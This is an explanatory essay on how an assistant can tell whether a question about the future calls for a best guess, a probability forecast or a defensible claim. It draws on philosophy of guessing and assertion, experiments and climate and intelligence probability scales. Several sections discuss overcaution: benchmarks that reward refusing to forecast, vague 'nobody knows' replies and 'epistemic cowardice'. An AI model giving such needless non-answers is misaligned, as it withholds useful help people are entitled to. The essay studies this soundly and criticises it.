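# Inferring whether a user wants a best guess or a defensible claim

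## Three kinds of answer to a question about the future

People ask about the future for different purposes, and an answer that serves one purpose can fail another. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant, "Will the bridge open by the end of June?" The assistant finds that crews have finished the deck, the bridge authority has announced a June opening, and one safety inspection remains. Of ten comparable bridges at the same stage, seven opened on schedule. The assistant puts the probability at 0.7.

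A friend making conversation asks the question. A good reply is "Yeah, I'd guess so."

A shop owner asks it while deciding when to sign a lease near the bridge. A good reply is longer: "I think there's about a 70 percent chance it opens by the end of June and a 90 percent chance by the end of September. Seven of ten similar bridges opened on time from this stage, and the final inspection is the main thing that could delay this one. If a summer without bridge traffic would hurt you, you could try to tie the start of the lease to the opening."

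A reporter who asks the same question needs a sentence to print. The assistant might offer "The bridge authority says it plans to open the bridge in June, after a final safety inspection", and then add, "I estimate about a 70 percent chance that it opens in June, so I wouldn't write that it will."

A question's *register* is the kind of answer it calls for. The friend wanted a *best guess*, the answer a speaker would pick if they had to choose, which may not be well supported. The shop owner wanted a *considered forecast*, meaning a probability, or a range with a probability, based on weighing the evidence. The reporter wanted a *defensible claim*, a statement whose grounds can be shown to a third party and would justify it even if events went the other way. If the inspectors find a crack and the opening slips to August, the reporter's sentence needs no correction, because it reports what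 the authority said and an editor can check that.

### What stays at 0.7

*Credence* is the probability a speaker assigns to a statement. Someone who is indifferent to risk and has a credence of 0.7 that the bridge will open by June would pay up to 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it does. That price is the same whether the asker is making small talk or facing a print deadline, because neither affects the bridge inspection.

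AI companies have written versions of this principle into their rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, addresses it under sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. It says that the factual content of a reply to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases the question. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a similar document for the Claude models, tells Claude to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. Both rules let the assistant word its answers differently for different people.

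The *grain* of the answer, or how precise it is, does change. "June 12" is finer than "this summer". A coarser statement is a different claim with its own credence. The assistant might, without contradiction, hold a credence of 0.45 for an opening by June 15, 0.7 for one by June 30 and 0.9 for one by the end of September. Its credence can't fall as the window widens, because an opening by June 15 is also an opening by June 30. A speaker who moves from "June" to "this year" makes a safer claim without changing their mind.

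The same goes for the reporter's sentence. The assistant is almost certain that the authority *plans* a June opening, since the announcement is on record, but it still puts the probability of a June opening at 0.7. A reader can easily mistake the first claim for the second, so the reply to the reporter included the estimate.

Wording changes too. A *hedge* is wording that weakens a speaker's commitment, such as "probably" or "I think". "I'd guess" is hedge enough for the friend. It may not be enough for the shop owner. Say that signing now, compared with waiting, gains the shop $10,000 if the bridge opens by June and loses it $30,000 if it doesn't. At a credence of 0.7 the expected result is

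$$0.7 \times 10{,}000 - 0.3 \times 30{,}000 = -2{,}000,$$

so the owner should wait. At 0.8 the same sum comes to plus $2,000 and the owner should sign. In ordinary speech both credences come out as "probably".

OpenAI's guidance fits this case awkwardly. In the October 2025 wording, the assistant should communicate uncertainty whenever that would or should influence what the user does, and a lease plainly qualifies. But the default is conversational language like "I think" or "it might be", with no percentages unless the user or developer explicitly requests them. The shop owner never asked for a number, though the decision turns on one. One could argue that anybody who mentions a lease has requested a number in all but words; a literal reading of "explicitly" gets them "probably". (OpenAI has revised the document since, including in August 2026.)

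Finally, the replies differ in how much evidence they show. *Support* is the amount and quality of evidence behind a credence, and it is separate from the credence itself. A credence of 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads has very strong support, while a stranger who has never heard of the bridge may also say 0.5 with no support. An assistant that had seen one headline might give the same 0.7 as the assistant with the ten-bridge record, but a single new fact would probably change the first assistant's credence much more. The friend doesn't need to see any evidence, the shop owner needs the main reasons, and the reporter needs a source to name.

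The outcome for the bridge alone can't show whether 0.7 was a good number. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and how often the statements prove true. Of all the statements to which a well-calibrated speaker gives 70 percent, about seven in ten come true.

### A real bridge in June 2026

The opening of the Gordie Howe International Bridge, which joins Detroit to Windsor, Ontario, is a real version of the example. President Trump threatened in February to block it. On June 8 the bridge authority said that the opening was on track for "the coming weeks", while Detroit media gave June 15 as the expected date (Reuters, *New US-Canada bridge nears opening despite Trump threat to block it*). A day later Global News quoted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, as saying, "The bridge will be open at the end of the week." But on June 11 the two countries put off the opening over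 "outstanding issues" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Opening of Canada-US bridge that Trump threatened to block is delayed*). The bridge opened to traffic in late July (Associated Press, 2026, *Canada's awkward tariff summer*).

Carney's statement was specific and unhedged, and it held up for two days. The authority's less specific statement held up better, although only if "the coming weeks" can mean seven weeks. A reporter who attributed either statement to its speaker was accurate, because the report claimed only that the speaker had said it.

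Carney seems to have had some grounds for his claim. Cappelletti noted that invitations to the opening had gone out that week, after a conversation between Michigan's governor and the White House chief of staff. But Global News also reported, in the same report, the White House's statement that Trump's position "has not changed", so there was a publicly known reason to hedge. If a forecaster had given a 70 percent chance of a June opening, the delay would have counted slightly against them but would not have proved the forecast wrong.

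### "Nobody knows"

A speaker who is unsure when the Golden Gate Bridge opened can look it up, but nobody can look up whether a bridge will open by June, because there is no answer yet. "Nobody knows" is therefore true of practically every open question about the future. It is equally true whether the bridge has a 99%, 70% or 5% chance of opening by June, so it doesn't help the asker tell these cases apart. It also can't turn out false, which makes it attractive to anyone who worries about blame.

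An *abstention* is a reply that gives no answer, such as "I don't know" or a refusal to predict. Researchers who build tests for language models have often treated abstention as the right response to questions about the future. *Knowledge of Knowledge* (2023) classed questions about future events as inherently lacking definitive answers. *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!* (2024) included a category of "futuristic questions", about a future "we cannot know", with the top-performing stock of 2030 as its example. Abstention seems sensible for that question, because there are thousands of stocks and any single pick is unlikely to be right. The bridge question fits the same definition, even though it has only two possible answers and there is a good deal of evidence about it.

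*RefusalBench* (2025) has a case closer to everyday business. The model is told that last quarter's sales were $10 million and is asked about next quarter's, and the expected response is a refusal. A manager who asked that question would presumably be happy with "around $10 million, if nothing changes". The refusal can be defended on the grounds that the benchmark concerns models that answer from a supplied text, and this text has no figure for next quarter.

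*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets and labels questions about unknown future events "should abstain". It leaves out the counterfactual questions (what would have happened if…) from one of its source datasets because a user might prefer the model to speculate or hypothesize in response. The same doubt seems to apply to the bridge question.

Their label is less strict than it sounds, though, because they define abstention to include replies that communicate uncertainty or caveats. Both the shop owner's 70 percent and "nobody knows" could count as abstentions under that definition, so the label would not separate the two.

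Other researchers count a hedged guess as an answer. The grading instructions of *TRAPSBench* (2026), a set of physics questions about videos, accept "I'm not entirely sure, but it appears to go left" as an answer. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a benchmark for robots that answer questions about their surroundings, treats "Most likely red" the same way. Neither benchmark deals with forecasts, but drawing the line between hedged answers and abstentions is more useful for forecasts too. "Yeah, I'd guess so" and "about 70 percent" are then hedged answers, and "it's impossible to say" is an abstention. "About 50 percent" is harder to classify. It leans neither way, but the shop owner can still learn from it not to plan as if the odds were nine in ten.

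Forecasts can also be checked once the outcome is known. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) compared models' forecasts with what later happened, using the Brier score, a penalty that grows with the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. In one test, the median penalty ranged from 0.18 for the best model to 0.30 for the worst. Those models are old now, so the figures are no guide to current ability. But the spread means some forecasts were considerably better than others, a difference that would have been lost if every answer had been "nobody knows".

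### Two opposite errors

A listener can mistake a guess for an established claim. Suppose the reporter gets a slightly brisker version of the friend's reply, "Yeah, it'll open by June." The assistant only leans towards yes, but the reporter can't tell that and prints that the bridge will open. The shop owner, given the same words, signs the lease, with an expected loss of $2,000. This mistake is easy to make with language models, at least on questions of fact, where *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge.

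The opposite error is to give a careful non-answer to someone who wanted a guess. The friend asks about the bridge and hears that it is not possible to say, because construction timelines depend on weather, inspections and regulatory approval. Those factors are real, but the friend knows no more than before. Anthropic calls one version of this "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately vague or non-committal answers that aim to avoid controversy or placate people, and counts it as a breach of honesty. Because that definition depends on motive, it may not cover a model that gives vague answers out of habit, even though those answers don't help the friend either.

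Declining to predict is sometimes right. In one of OpenAI's worked examples, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them. In the approved reply, the assistant says it can't predict how she'll respond and offers to talk about rebuilding trust. In the rejected reply, it says with certainty that she'll forgive them. The assistant has almost no evidence on which to base a probability, and the user may not want a forecast. In the bridge example, the assistant has plenty of evidence and the user would like an answer.

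Both errors can occur in the same product. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a March update to GPT-5.3 Instant, then a ChatGPT model, as reducing both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". Hedging more or less across the board can't achieve this, because reducing one problem makes the other worse. The assistant has to hedge more with some people and less with others, so it needs to know which kind of answer each person wants.

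In the example, we knew why each person was asking. An assistant often gets only the question "Will the bridge open by June?" from someone it knows nothing about. Anthropic tells Claude to identify "what is actually being asked and what underlying need might be behind it", which is the right task but not a method for doing it. So one question is how to infer the register from the wording, the setting and anything else the asker has revealed.

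The other question is how to grade a reply when the register is unclear. OpenAI ranks outcomes in this order: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, a confident wrong answer. Nobody can place a reply about the bridge on that list until the bridge opens or June ends. Before then, an assistant with a credence of 0.7 that says "probably yes" has a 70 percent chance of second place and a 30 percent chance of fourth, while one that abstains is sure to get third. Whether answering is better than abstaining depends on how much better each outcome is than the next. The ranking doesn't show that, but a *scoring rule*, a formula that turns a reply and the outcome into points, does. The *grader*, the person or model that scores the reply, still has to decide what the user was asking for in those six words before choosing a rule.

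## How people choose a guess

A best guess has to tell the listener something, so it isn't simply the statement the speaker is most confident in. If you ask someone who will win the next football World Cup, they won't say "some country will", although no other answer is as likely to be true. If a friend asks when a bridge will open, "by mid-June" could easily turn out wrong, but it is a much better reply than "at some point", which is nearly certain and tells the friend nothing.

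A guess doesn't have to be more likely true than false. In *Good Guesses*, Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) imagine a student, Latif, who has to choose between four law schools. Of past applicants with the same offers, 38% went to Yale, 30% to Harvard, 20% to Stanford and 12% to NYU. "Yale" is a natural guess about where Latif will go, while "Not Yale" would be a very odd one, even though it has a 62% chance of being right.

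Their explanation is that a guesser wants to be right and also wants to be informative, and that these aims compete. They measure informativeness by the share of the possible answers that a guess rules out. "Yale" rules out three of the four schools, and "Yale or Harvard" rules out two. The expected value of a guess $p$ is then

$$E(p) = P(p) \times J^{\,s(p)},$$

where $P(p)$ is the guesser's credence in $p$, $s(p)$ is the share of possible answers that $p$ rules out, and $J$ is the weight the guesser puts on informativeness. $J$ is never less than 1. A false guess is worth nothing. A true guess that rules nothing out is worth 1, and a true guess that ruled out nearly everything would be worth nearly $J$. At $J = 1$ only truth counts, so the empty answer wins.

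### A five-horse race

Tadeg Quillien, a cognitive scientist, opens the blog post *Experimenting With Guesses* (2025) with a race between Ajax (40% likely to win), Benji (38%), Cody (18%), Dusty (3%) and Ember (1%). "Ajax" rules out four horses of five, so it is worth $0.40 \times J^{4/5}$. "Ajax or Benji" is worth $0.78 \times J^{3/5}$. The shorter guess is better when

$$J^{1/5} > \frac{0.78}{0.40} = 1.95, \quad\text{that is, when } J > 1.95^5 \approx 28.$$

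The same comparison between "Ajax or Benji" and "Ajax, Benji or Cody" gives $(0.96/0.78)^5$, or about 2.8. Working through the rest gives a best guess for every $J$:

| $J$ | Best guess | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.05 | One of the five | 100% |
| 1.05 to 1.17 | Anyone but Ember | 99% |
| 1.17 to 2.8 | Ajax, Benji or Cody | 96% |
| 2.8 to 28 | Ajax or Benji | 78% |
| Above 28 | Ajax | 40% |

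No value of $J$ would put "Cody or Ember" in the table. It rules out three horses, as does "Ajax or Benji", so $J$ multiplies both guesses' probabilities by the same amount. Those probabilities are 0.19 and 0.78, so "Cody or Ember" is worth about a quarter as much for any $J$. The same argument applies to any guess that includes one horse and leaves out a likelier one, since swapping the two makes the guess more probable without changing how many horses it rules out. "Ajax or Ember" is excluded for this reason, even though it is one point more likely to be right than "Ajax".

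All five rows use the same five probabilities. Someone who says "Ajax" and someone who says "Ajax, Benji or Cody" may agree on all of those probabilities. Their guesses differ in grain, or how specific they are, and $J$ is a way to quantify that difference.

### It depends what you ask

How informative an answer is depends on the question, so changing the question can change the guess. In the bridge example, if the friend asks when it will open, the sensible answers, with the assistant's credences, are by June 15 (0.45), in the second half of June (0.25), between July and September (0.2), or later (0.1). For any $J$ above about 5.9, the best guess is "by June 15". If the friend instead asks, "Will it open by June 15?", the two possible answers are equally informative, so the best guess is the likelier one, "no" (0.55), which contradicts the first guess.

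Dorst and Mandelkern accept results like this because they think a guess is always about a particular question. Teague, in *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry*, finds that hard to accept. People often tackle a big question by splitting it into small ones, as when they ask whether the butler did it to work out who the murderer is. This strategy makes sense only if the answers to the small questions constrain the answer to the big one. But someone who considers the five horses one at a time will guess "no" for each, which together imply that no horse wins. Teague also rejects the explanation that people lose track of which question they are answering. It sounds wrong to guess that Latif won't go to Yale while wondering which of the four schools, including Yale, Latif will choose, even though anyone who says this has both questions in mind.

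Teague offers no solution. The puzzle seems less serious for a speaker who can give a number, because "by June 15 is most likely, at 45 percent" answers both questions about the bridge without contradiction. It is a problem when the user gets only a one-word guess and then relies on it.

Skipper, in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, objects to a different effect of the question. If ten outsiders with a 0.1% chance each replace Ember, Ajax's and Benji's chances stay the same, but the race now has 14 horses, and "Ajax" beats "Ajax or Benji" only when $J$ exceeds $1.95^{14}$, or more than 11,000. Dorst and Mandelkern found the same behaviour in a blog post on overconfidence. In an election where Joe has a 50% chance, Don has 10% and forty others have 1% each, they calculate that guessing "Joe" takes a $J$ of over 2,000. They take this to show that many sensible guesses need a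 high $J$, but it could equally be a sign that the scale is wrong, since "Joe" doesn't seem a daring guess.

Skipper's repair is to measure informativeness by a logarithm:

$$E(p) = P(p) \times J^{\,\ln(n/c)},$$

where $n$ is the number of possible answers and $c$ is the number that the guess leaves open. When two guesses about the same question are compared, $n$ now cancels out. In the horse race, "Ajax" wins when $J$ is above about 2.6 and "Ajax or Benji" wins between about 1.7 and 2.6, however many outsiders share the last 1%.

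The new formula also has a neutral point at $J = e$ (about 2.72), where every guess is worth the same if all the answers are equally likely, just as a risk-neutral gambler is indifferent between fair bets. The original formula has no such point. Under it, a guesser with a $J$ of 4 is indifferent between "heads" and "heads or tails" for a coin, but prefers to name exactly four of the six numbers for a die roll, which is hard to explain.

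The repair seems to have a drawback. If three horses have chances of 50%, 26% and 24%, Skipper's formula never makes the two-horse guess the best. Dorst and Mandelkern think a guesser should be free to name any number of horses. Skipper replies that it is rather odd to name the second horse and leave out the third when their chances are so close. What people do in such cases is an empirical question.

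### Guessing the colour of a ball

*Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty* (Quillien, Bramley and Lucas, 2025) tested Dorst and Mandelkern's formula on people. Participants saw a box of 12 balls in four colours and completed the sentence "The ball drawn from the box will probably be:" by clicking one or more colours. Each did this for 13 boxes with different mixtures. The researchers recruited 98 people and kept the 64 who passed two attention checks. The draws lay in the future, but participants could count the balls, so the experiment shows how people put known odds into words and can't show how they would arrive at the odds for a bridge.

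Hardly anybody made a guess like "Cody or Ember". In 98% of guesses, every colour included was at least as common as every colour left out, compared with an expected 41% for random clicking. When one colour had nine of the 12 balls, almost everyone named only that colour, and when there were three balls of each colour, almost everyone named all four. People's guesses differed more for boxes between these extremes. Over all the boxes, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the share of participants who made each guess, compared with 0.43 for a model in which people simply prefer the most probable statement.

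The best-fitting $J$ was 3.01, but this value doesn't apply to questions about horses or bridges, because the fitted model also allowed for people exaggerating the differences between colours, and because $J$ depends on the number of possible answers, as Skipper pointed out. The sentence participants had to complete may also have mattered. "The ball will probably be red, green, blue or yellow" sounds strange, so the word "probably" could have led them to name fewer colours.

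Two earlier experiments by the same researchers suggest that the task makes a large difference. In them, 77 people saw similar boxes but rated ready-made guesses from bad to good instead of composing their own. About half rated the guesses more or less by probability, and the best-fitting $J$ for each group as a whole was 1. One of the experiments asked participants to imagine they were answering a friend, which didn't change this. Quillien and colleagues think that rating is an unnatural task, and that probability may be the only standard of a good guess that people have an explicit concept of. If so, people may judge others' guesses by a different standard from the one they follow when they guess.

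Quillien and colleagues have their own theory, in which a guess is a compressed report of everything the speaker believes about the possible outcomes. A listener who hears "red or green" infers that red and green are each more likely than the other colours, and has no reason to separate the two. If the listener takes a named colour to be, say, four times as likely as an unnamed one, "red or green" turns into 40% each for red and green and 10% each for blue and yellow. The speaker picks the guess that makes the listener's picture, $Q$, as close as possible to the speaker's own, $P$. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

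$$D = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i},$$

which is zero when the two match.

The two theories usually agree, but they differ on a box with five red balls, three green, three yellow and one blue. Suppose a named colour counts as twice as likely as an unnamed one, which is close to the value that fitted the data. The divergence is then 0.056 for "red", 0.065 for "red or green", 0.046 for "red, green or yellow" and 0.121 for all four. The two-colour guess is worse than the one-colour and three-colour guesses because it suggests that green is more likely than yellow. Quillien and colleagues prove that Dorst and Mandelkern's formula can't rank the two-colour guess below both of those guesses at any value of $J$. Most participants named one colour or three, as the compression theory predicts. Over all the boxes, the compression theory's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the data.

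However, the evidence for compression is mixed. When participants were analysed individually, the trade-off formula fitted 27 best and compression fitted 15 best. Some of the 27 may just have been saving effort, since each extra colour took an extra click. Skipper's version also gets the awkward box right. At the actual odds, it never makes "red or green" the best guess, and it predicts the same dip, though a shallow one, near the point where "red" overtakes the three-colour guess. So the data are stronger evidence against one way of measuring informativeness than against the idea of a trade-off.

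A further experiment reversed the task. Thirty-six participants read a guess by someone called Bill and judged which of two boxes he had been looking at. Their average judgments correlated at 0.79 with the compression model's predictions. A model of Bill as someone who cares only about being right did equally well, so this experiment can't be used to distinguish between theories of how people guess. It does show that listeners infer more from a guess than its literal content. A guess that names all four colours is true of every box, yet participants drew strong conclusions from it about what Bill had seen.

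This means that empty answers can mislead. If the assistant has a credence of 0.7 that the bridge will open by June but says that it "might open by June or might not", the friend may reasonably conclude that the chances are about even.

### Precise and wrong, or vague and right

The formula gives a false guess no value, however close it is, but people give some credit for being close. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Yaniv and Foster asked participants to rank coarse and fine estimates of quantities. For one item, which Yaniv and Foster (1997) recount, the true value was 159, and 90% of participants preferred the estimate "140 to 150" to "50 to 300", even though only the wider range contains 159.

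Yaniv and Foster had argued earlier, in *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (1990), that people judge an error relative to the grain of the answer. If something happened in 1892, "1885" and "the 1880s" are both several years out, but the error is larger for an answer that names a single year. Their 1995 model puts this together with a penalty for vagueness. For an estimate with midpoint $m$ and width $w$, and a true value $t$, the loss is

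$$L = \frac{|t - m|}{w} + \alpha \ln w,$$

where a lower loss means a better estimate and $\alpha$ is the weight on being precise.

The original data are lost, so Quillien and colleagues ran a new version with 98 participants and 20 pairs of estimates. One question was how many countries belong to the United Nations (193), and 76% of participants preferred "165 to 185", which is wrong, to "40 to 300", which is right. With the $\alpha$ of 0.49 that fitted the new data best, the model's losses for these estimates are about 2.4 and 2.8, so the majority chose the one with the lower loss. A clear majority chose the lower-loss estimate in 18 of the 20 pairs, and participants were split on the other two.

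These were general knowledge questions, and participants saw the right answer before they judged. People may judge a forecast that has just failed more harshly. *The Boundary Effect* (2018), which covers predictions given as ranges, such as temperature forecasts, hypothesizes that people see an outcome outside the range as a different kind of miss from one inside the range but far from the middle. If that is right, a forecaster could seem more accurate just by widening the range, which is the opposite of the lesson from the United Nations question.

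People also favor precision when they produce estimates. When asked for a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value, people typically give one that contains it 40 to 60% of the time. The usual explanation is overconfidence, but Dorst and Mandelkern suggest in their blog post that people treat the request as one for a guess and give a range narrow enough to be useful. They cite a study in which participants gave ten such ranges and then estimated how many were right. The average answer was six, so the participants weren't 90% confident in their own ranges. In another study, ranges that were meant to be 80% certain contained the true value 39% of the time when people gave them directly, and 57% when they gave the lower and upper limits as separate answers. Giving the limits separately removes the incentive to be narrow, since one number is as informative as another.

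A commenter on the post objected that this doesn't make the behaviour rational, because a participant who understood what a 90% range means and was paid for accuracy should give a wider one. Dorst replied that most of the studies don't pay for accuracy in a way that would encourage honest ranges. Both could be right, but either way, people asked for something close to a considered forecast often give a best guess. The evidence again comes from general-knowledge questions.

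People who know very little face a harder choice, because any range they could trust would be too wide to be useful. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that such people often answered memory questions more precisely than their confidence justified, even though they were free to be as vague as they liked. They could avoid the choice when "don't know" was an option. The formula doesn't include that option, and Dorst and Mandelkern regard refusing to guess as opting out of the question.

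### Whose *J*?

Dorst and Mandelkern treat $J$ as a part of the guesser's state of mind that can shift from one question to the next, rather like an attitude to risk. Speakers reveal it in phrases like "Yale, surely" or "I'd guess Yale, but it's hard to say". Practical stakes don't set it directly. If somebody threatens to punch you unless you name the exact number of jellybeans in a jar, you'll say a number like "457", but you won't think any differently about the jar.

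When an assistant guesses, $J$ should reflect how much the asker values precision, whether that is the friend, the shop owner or the reporter, rather than how much the assistant does. The assistant therefore has to infer it. This goes beyond what Dorst and Mandelkern propose, but it fits well with an account that drops $J$. In *Better permissible guesses*, Linnemann and Azhar (2024) call a guess permissible if no other guess is at least as probable and at least as informative, and better in one of the two respects. In the horse race, only the five guesses in the table are permissible. The theory doesn't rank these five, and they say that choosing between them requires some outside value, such as profit or somebody's happiness. For an assistant, that value would come from the user's purpose.

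Linnemann and Azhar also distinguish choosing a guess from improving one. If someone asks how many penguins would fit in your kitchen, you could estimate how many fit in a shoebox, how many shoeboxes fit in a moving box and how many moving boxes fit in the kitchen, then multiply. This changes your credences, which no choice of $J$ can do. A user who wants this kind of work wants something closer to a considered forecast, even if the reply is a single number.

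Inferring whether the asker wants a best guess or a defensible claim therefore partly involves inferring their $J$. This determines how specific the answer should be, but it leaves out two things that matter to the shop owner and the reporter.

The formula treats every false guess alike, however much it would harm the person who relies on it. At a credence of 0.7, "yes, by June" is a better guess than "no" at every $J$. But the shop owner, who would lose three times as much from a late opening as they would gain from a punctual one, should still wait before signing. A $J$ below about 2 would change the guess to "it may or may not", but no value of $J$ would produce advice to wait.

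The formula also leaves out the evidence behind each credence, so a 0.7 based on ten comparable bridges leads to the same guess as a 0.7 based on one headline. The reporter's sentence, "the authority plans to open the bridge in June", doesn't qualify as a guess because it is compatible with both possible answers to the question. An assistant that has worked out how precise the user wants it to be still has to find out how a mistake would affect the user and whether the user will have to justify the answer to someone else.

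## What makes a claim about the future defensible

When the reporter files a story about the bridge, an editor may ask, "How do you know?" People can ask this about almost any flat statement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* recounts Peter Unger's 1975 observation that the question seems fair even when the speaker never claimed to know anything. A speaker who can't answer it usually backs down to "I think so" or "probably".

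In *Knowing and asserting*, Williamson (1996) compares assertion to a game and defends a rule for it, the *knowledge norm*, under which you must assert something only if you know it. This would explain why "It will open by June, but I don't know that it will" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true. Asserting the first half implies that the speaker knows it, and the second half denies that. "I think it will open by June, but I don't know that it will" sounds ordinary.

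Whether a claim can be stated flatly seems to depend on the kind of evidence for it as well as its probability. A single ticket in a 2,000-ticket lottery has a 99.95% chance of losing, yet many people find it wrong to tell the holder before the draw, "Your ticket will lose." Suppose a newspaper misprints one result in a thousand. Someone who has read the winning number there is slightly more likely to be mistaken, but can say "Your ticket lost" without anyone objecting.

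If the assistant has a credence of 0.7 that the bridge will open by June, it doesn't know that the bridge will, and under the knowledge norm it shouldn't say so without a hedge. It could instead say that the authority plans a June opening, which it does know.

### Predictions without knowledge

People often make flat predictions, usually without knowing that they will come true. Matthew Weiner's example is a naval captain, Jack Aubrey, who has watched French ships manoeuvre all day and tells a lieutenant, "The French will wait until nightfall to attack." Aubrey's statement seems proper even though he has only his long experience to go on and hasn't seen the French orders.

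Benton (2012), in *Assertion, Knowledge, and Predictions*, replies that predictions still show the usual signs of the norm. "The French will wait until nightfall, but I don't know that they will" sounds as bad as the sentence about the bridge. The lieutenant can also reasonably ask how Aubrey knows. In Weiner's own version of the story he does ask, and Aubrey retreats to "my prediction is that they will". Benton thinks listeners accept the unhedged prediction because somebody in a battle has to predict and everyone understands that nobody can know.

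In *Assertion and the Future*, Besson and Hattiangadi defend the norm differently. They think people often do know what will happen, because everyday standards for knowledge are modest. A meteorologist with good data can know that it will be sunny in Madrid tomorrow. But if it rains, the forecast was defective, even if it was well justified and the meteorologist did nothing wrong. On this view, Carney's statement that the bridge would be open by the end of the week was defective from the start, however good his information was.

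The knowledge norm, which permits asserting only what one knows, is an awkward standard for defensible claims about the future. A defensible prediction should remain defensible even if it turns out wrong, but an unhedged prediction that turns out wrong violates the norm, because nobody can know something false. A reporter can avoid this problem by asserting something known instead, such as the plan. Another option is to adopt a weaker norm. Jennifer Lackey proposes that an assertion must be reasonable to believe, and Mikkel Gerken proposes that the speaker must be able to give reasons for it, with the amount of support required depending on the context. Gerken's version is closest to what an editor wants.

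Suppose the assistant had enough evidence in May to say flatly, "It will open in June", and has heard nothing since. In July it can't say "It opened in June", although it has lost no evidence. Ninan (2022) argues in *Assertion, Evidence, and the Future* that people in this position lose knowledge simply because time has passed. Whatever the explanation, a model whose information stops in May shouldn't turn its forecast into a report when someone asks in July.

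Another approach is to give prediction a norm of its own. Benton and Turri (2014), in *Iffy predictions and proper expectations*, propose that you may predict something if and only if you properly expect it, meaning that your evidence makes it more likely than not. They place predictions on a scale of commitment:

- A guess needs no evidence and earns no credit if it turns out true.
- A prediction needs some evidence and earns partial credit.
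- An assertion needs knowledge and earns full credit.
- A guarantee needs the speaker to know that they know, and earns a bonus.

"I predict it will open by June" is therefore fine at a probability of 0.7, and so is "It will open by June" if the listener takes it as a prediction. "I predict it will open by June 15", at 0.45, falls short and should be offered as a guess. Benton and Turri admit that usage is looser. People "predict" the winner of a 64-team basketball tournament even when they give that team much less than an even chance. Benton and Turri suggest that when nobody could meet the usual standard, it shifts to picking the most likely option, though they aren't sure that such statements still count as predictions.

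The norm sets a low bar. It lets an assistant predict from one headline that a bridge will open in June, provided the headline makes that more likely than not. An assistant with data on ten comparable bridges may make the same prediction, but only the second has much evidence to show an editor.

### What "I think" does

People naturally say "I think it will open by June" at a credence of 0.7, but also at many other credences. Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016), in *Belief is weak*, argue that believing something only requires thinking it likely, whereas asserting it requires something closer to complete confidence. Part of their evidence is that "Claire will probably win, but it's not as if I think she'll win" sounds incoherent. On their view, the assistant may say "I think it will open by June" but not "It will open by June." Clarke, in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, disputes the linguistic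 tests behind this view and argues that the ordinary concept of belief is stronger.

In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) accept that belief is weak but think assertion is just as weak. Liam is 55% confident that a friend will bring Indian food to dinner and, when asked, says, "He'll bring Indian." A host says that 98 people are coming after all 98 guests have accepted, but if each has an independent 1% chance of dropping out, the chance that all 98 come is only 37%. A game-show contestant admits they don't know when the Seven Years' War began, is told to guess, and says, "The war started in 1760." If all of these assertions are acceptable, so is saying "It will open by June" with 70% confidence.

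Defenders of the knowledge norm can reply that these are guesses and predictions, and that assertions must meet a stricter standard. Mandelkern and Dorst say this reply fails unless there is an independent way to tell the categories apart. The disagreement matters less for the reporter than it might seem. Mandelkern and Dorst think standards vary with context, and are low for talk about the future because everyone understands that little certainty is available. The friend probably understands "It'll open by June" that way, but a newspaper reader who doesn't know who said it or on what evidence may not. Most of the evidence on both sides also consists of philosophers' judgments about which sentences sound odd, which is weak support for a claim about what readers will infer.

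*Hedged Assertion* (Benton and van Elswyk, 2020) divides hedges into those that report a weak attitude, such as "I think", and those that point to a weak source of evidence, such as "reportedly". A flat statement represents the speaker as knowing. A hedge represents the speaker as being in a weaker position, so the speaker takes on less responsibility for the truth of the claim. If the assistant's probability is 0.7, "It will open by June" misrepresents its position and "I think it will open by June" doesn't. Van Elswyk argues in *Hedged testimony* that a hedge also changes what the listener is entitled to believe. The shop owner who signs a lease after hearing "I think so" has less reason to complain than one who heard "It will".

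Some hedges can also become part of the claim, depending on the question. If the shop owner asks "How likely is a June opening?" and the assistant says "It will probably open in June", the claim is about the probability, so an August opening doesn't make it false. If the friend asks "When will it open?" and gets the same answer, the claim is about the opening date. An August opening then makes it wrong, although the hedge makes the mistake more forgivable.

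Neither effect gives the editor a reason to believe the claim. "I think it will open by June" reduces what the speaker is accountable for, but it gives no reason to expect the opening by then.

### Likelihood and confidence

Climate scientists and intelligence analysts have to make claims about the future that strangers will examine closely, and both groups have rules for separating how likely a claim is from how strong the evidence for it is. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) contains the rules for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The American intelligence rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies.

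The flawed 2002 US estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes used terms for confidence without explaining them, according to research from the US National Intelligence University. That estimate and the 9/11 attacks prompted Congress to require reviews of whether analysts properly express uncertainty.

Each scheme has seven terms for likelihood:

| IPCC term | Probability | Directive 203 term | Probability |
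|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
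| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |

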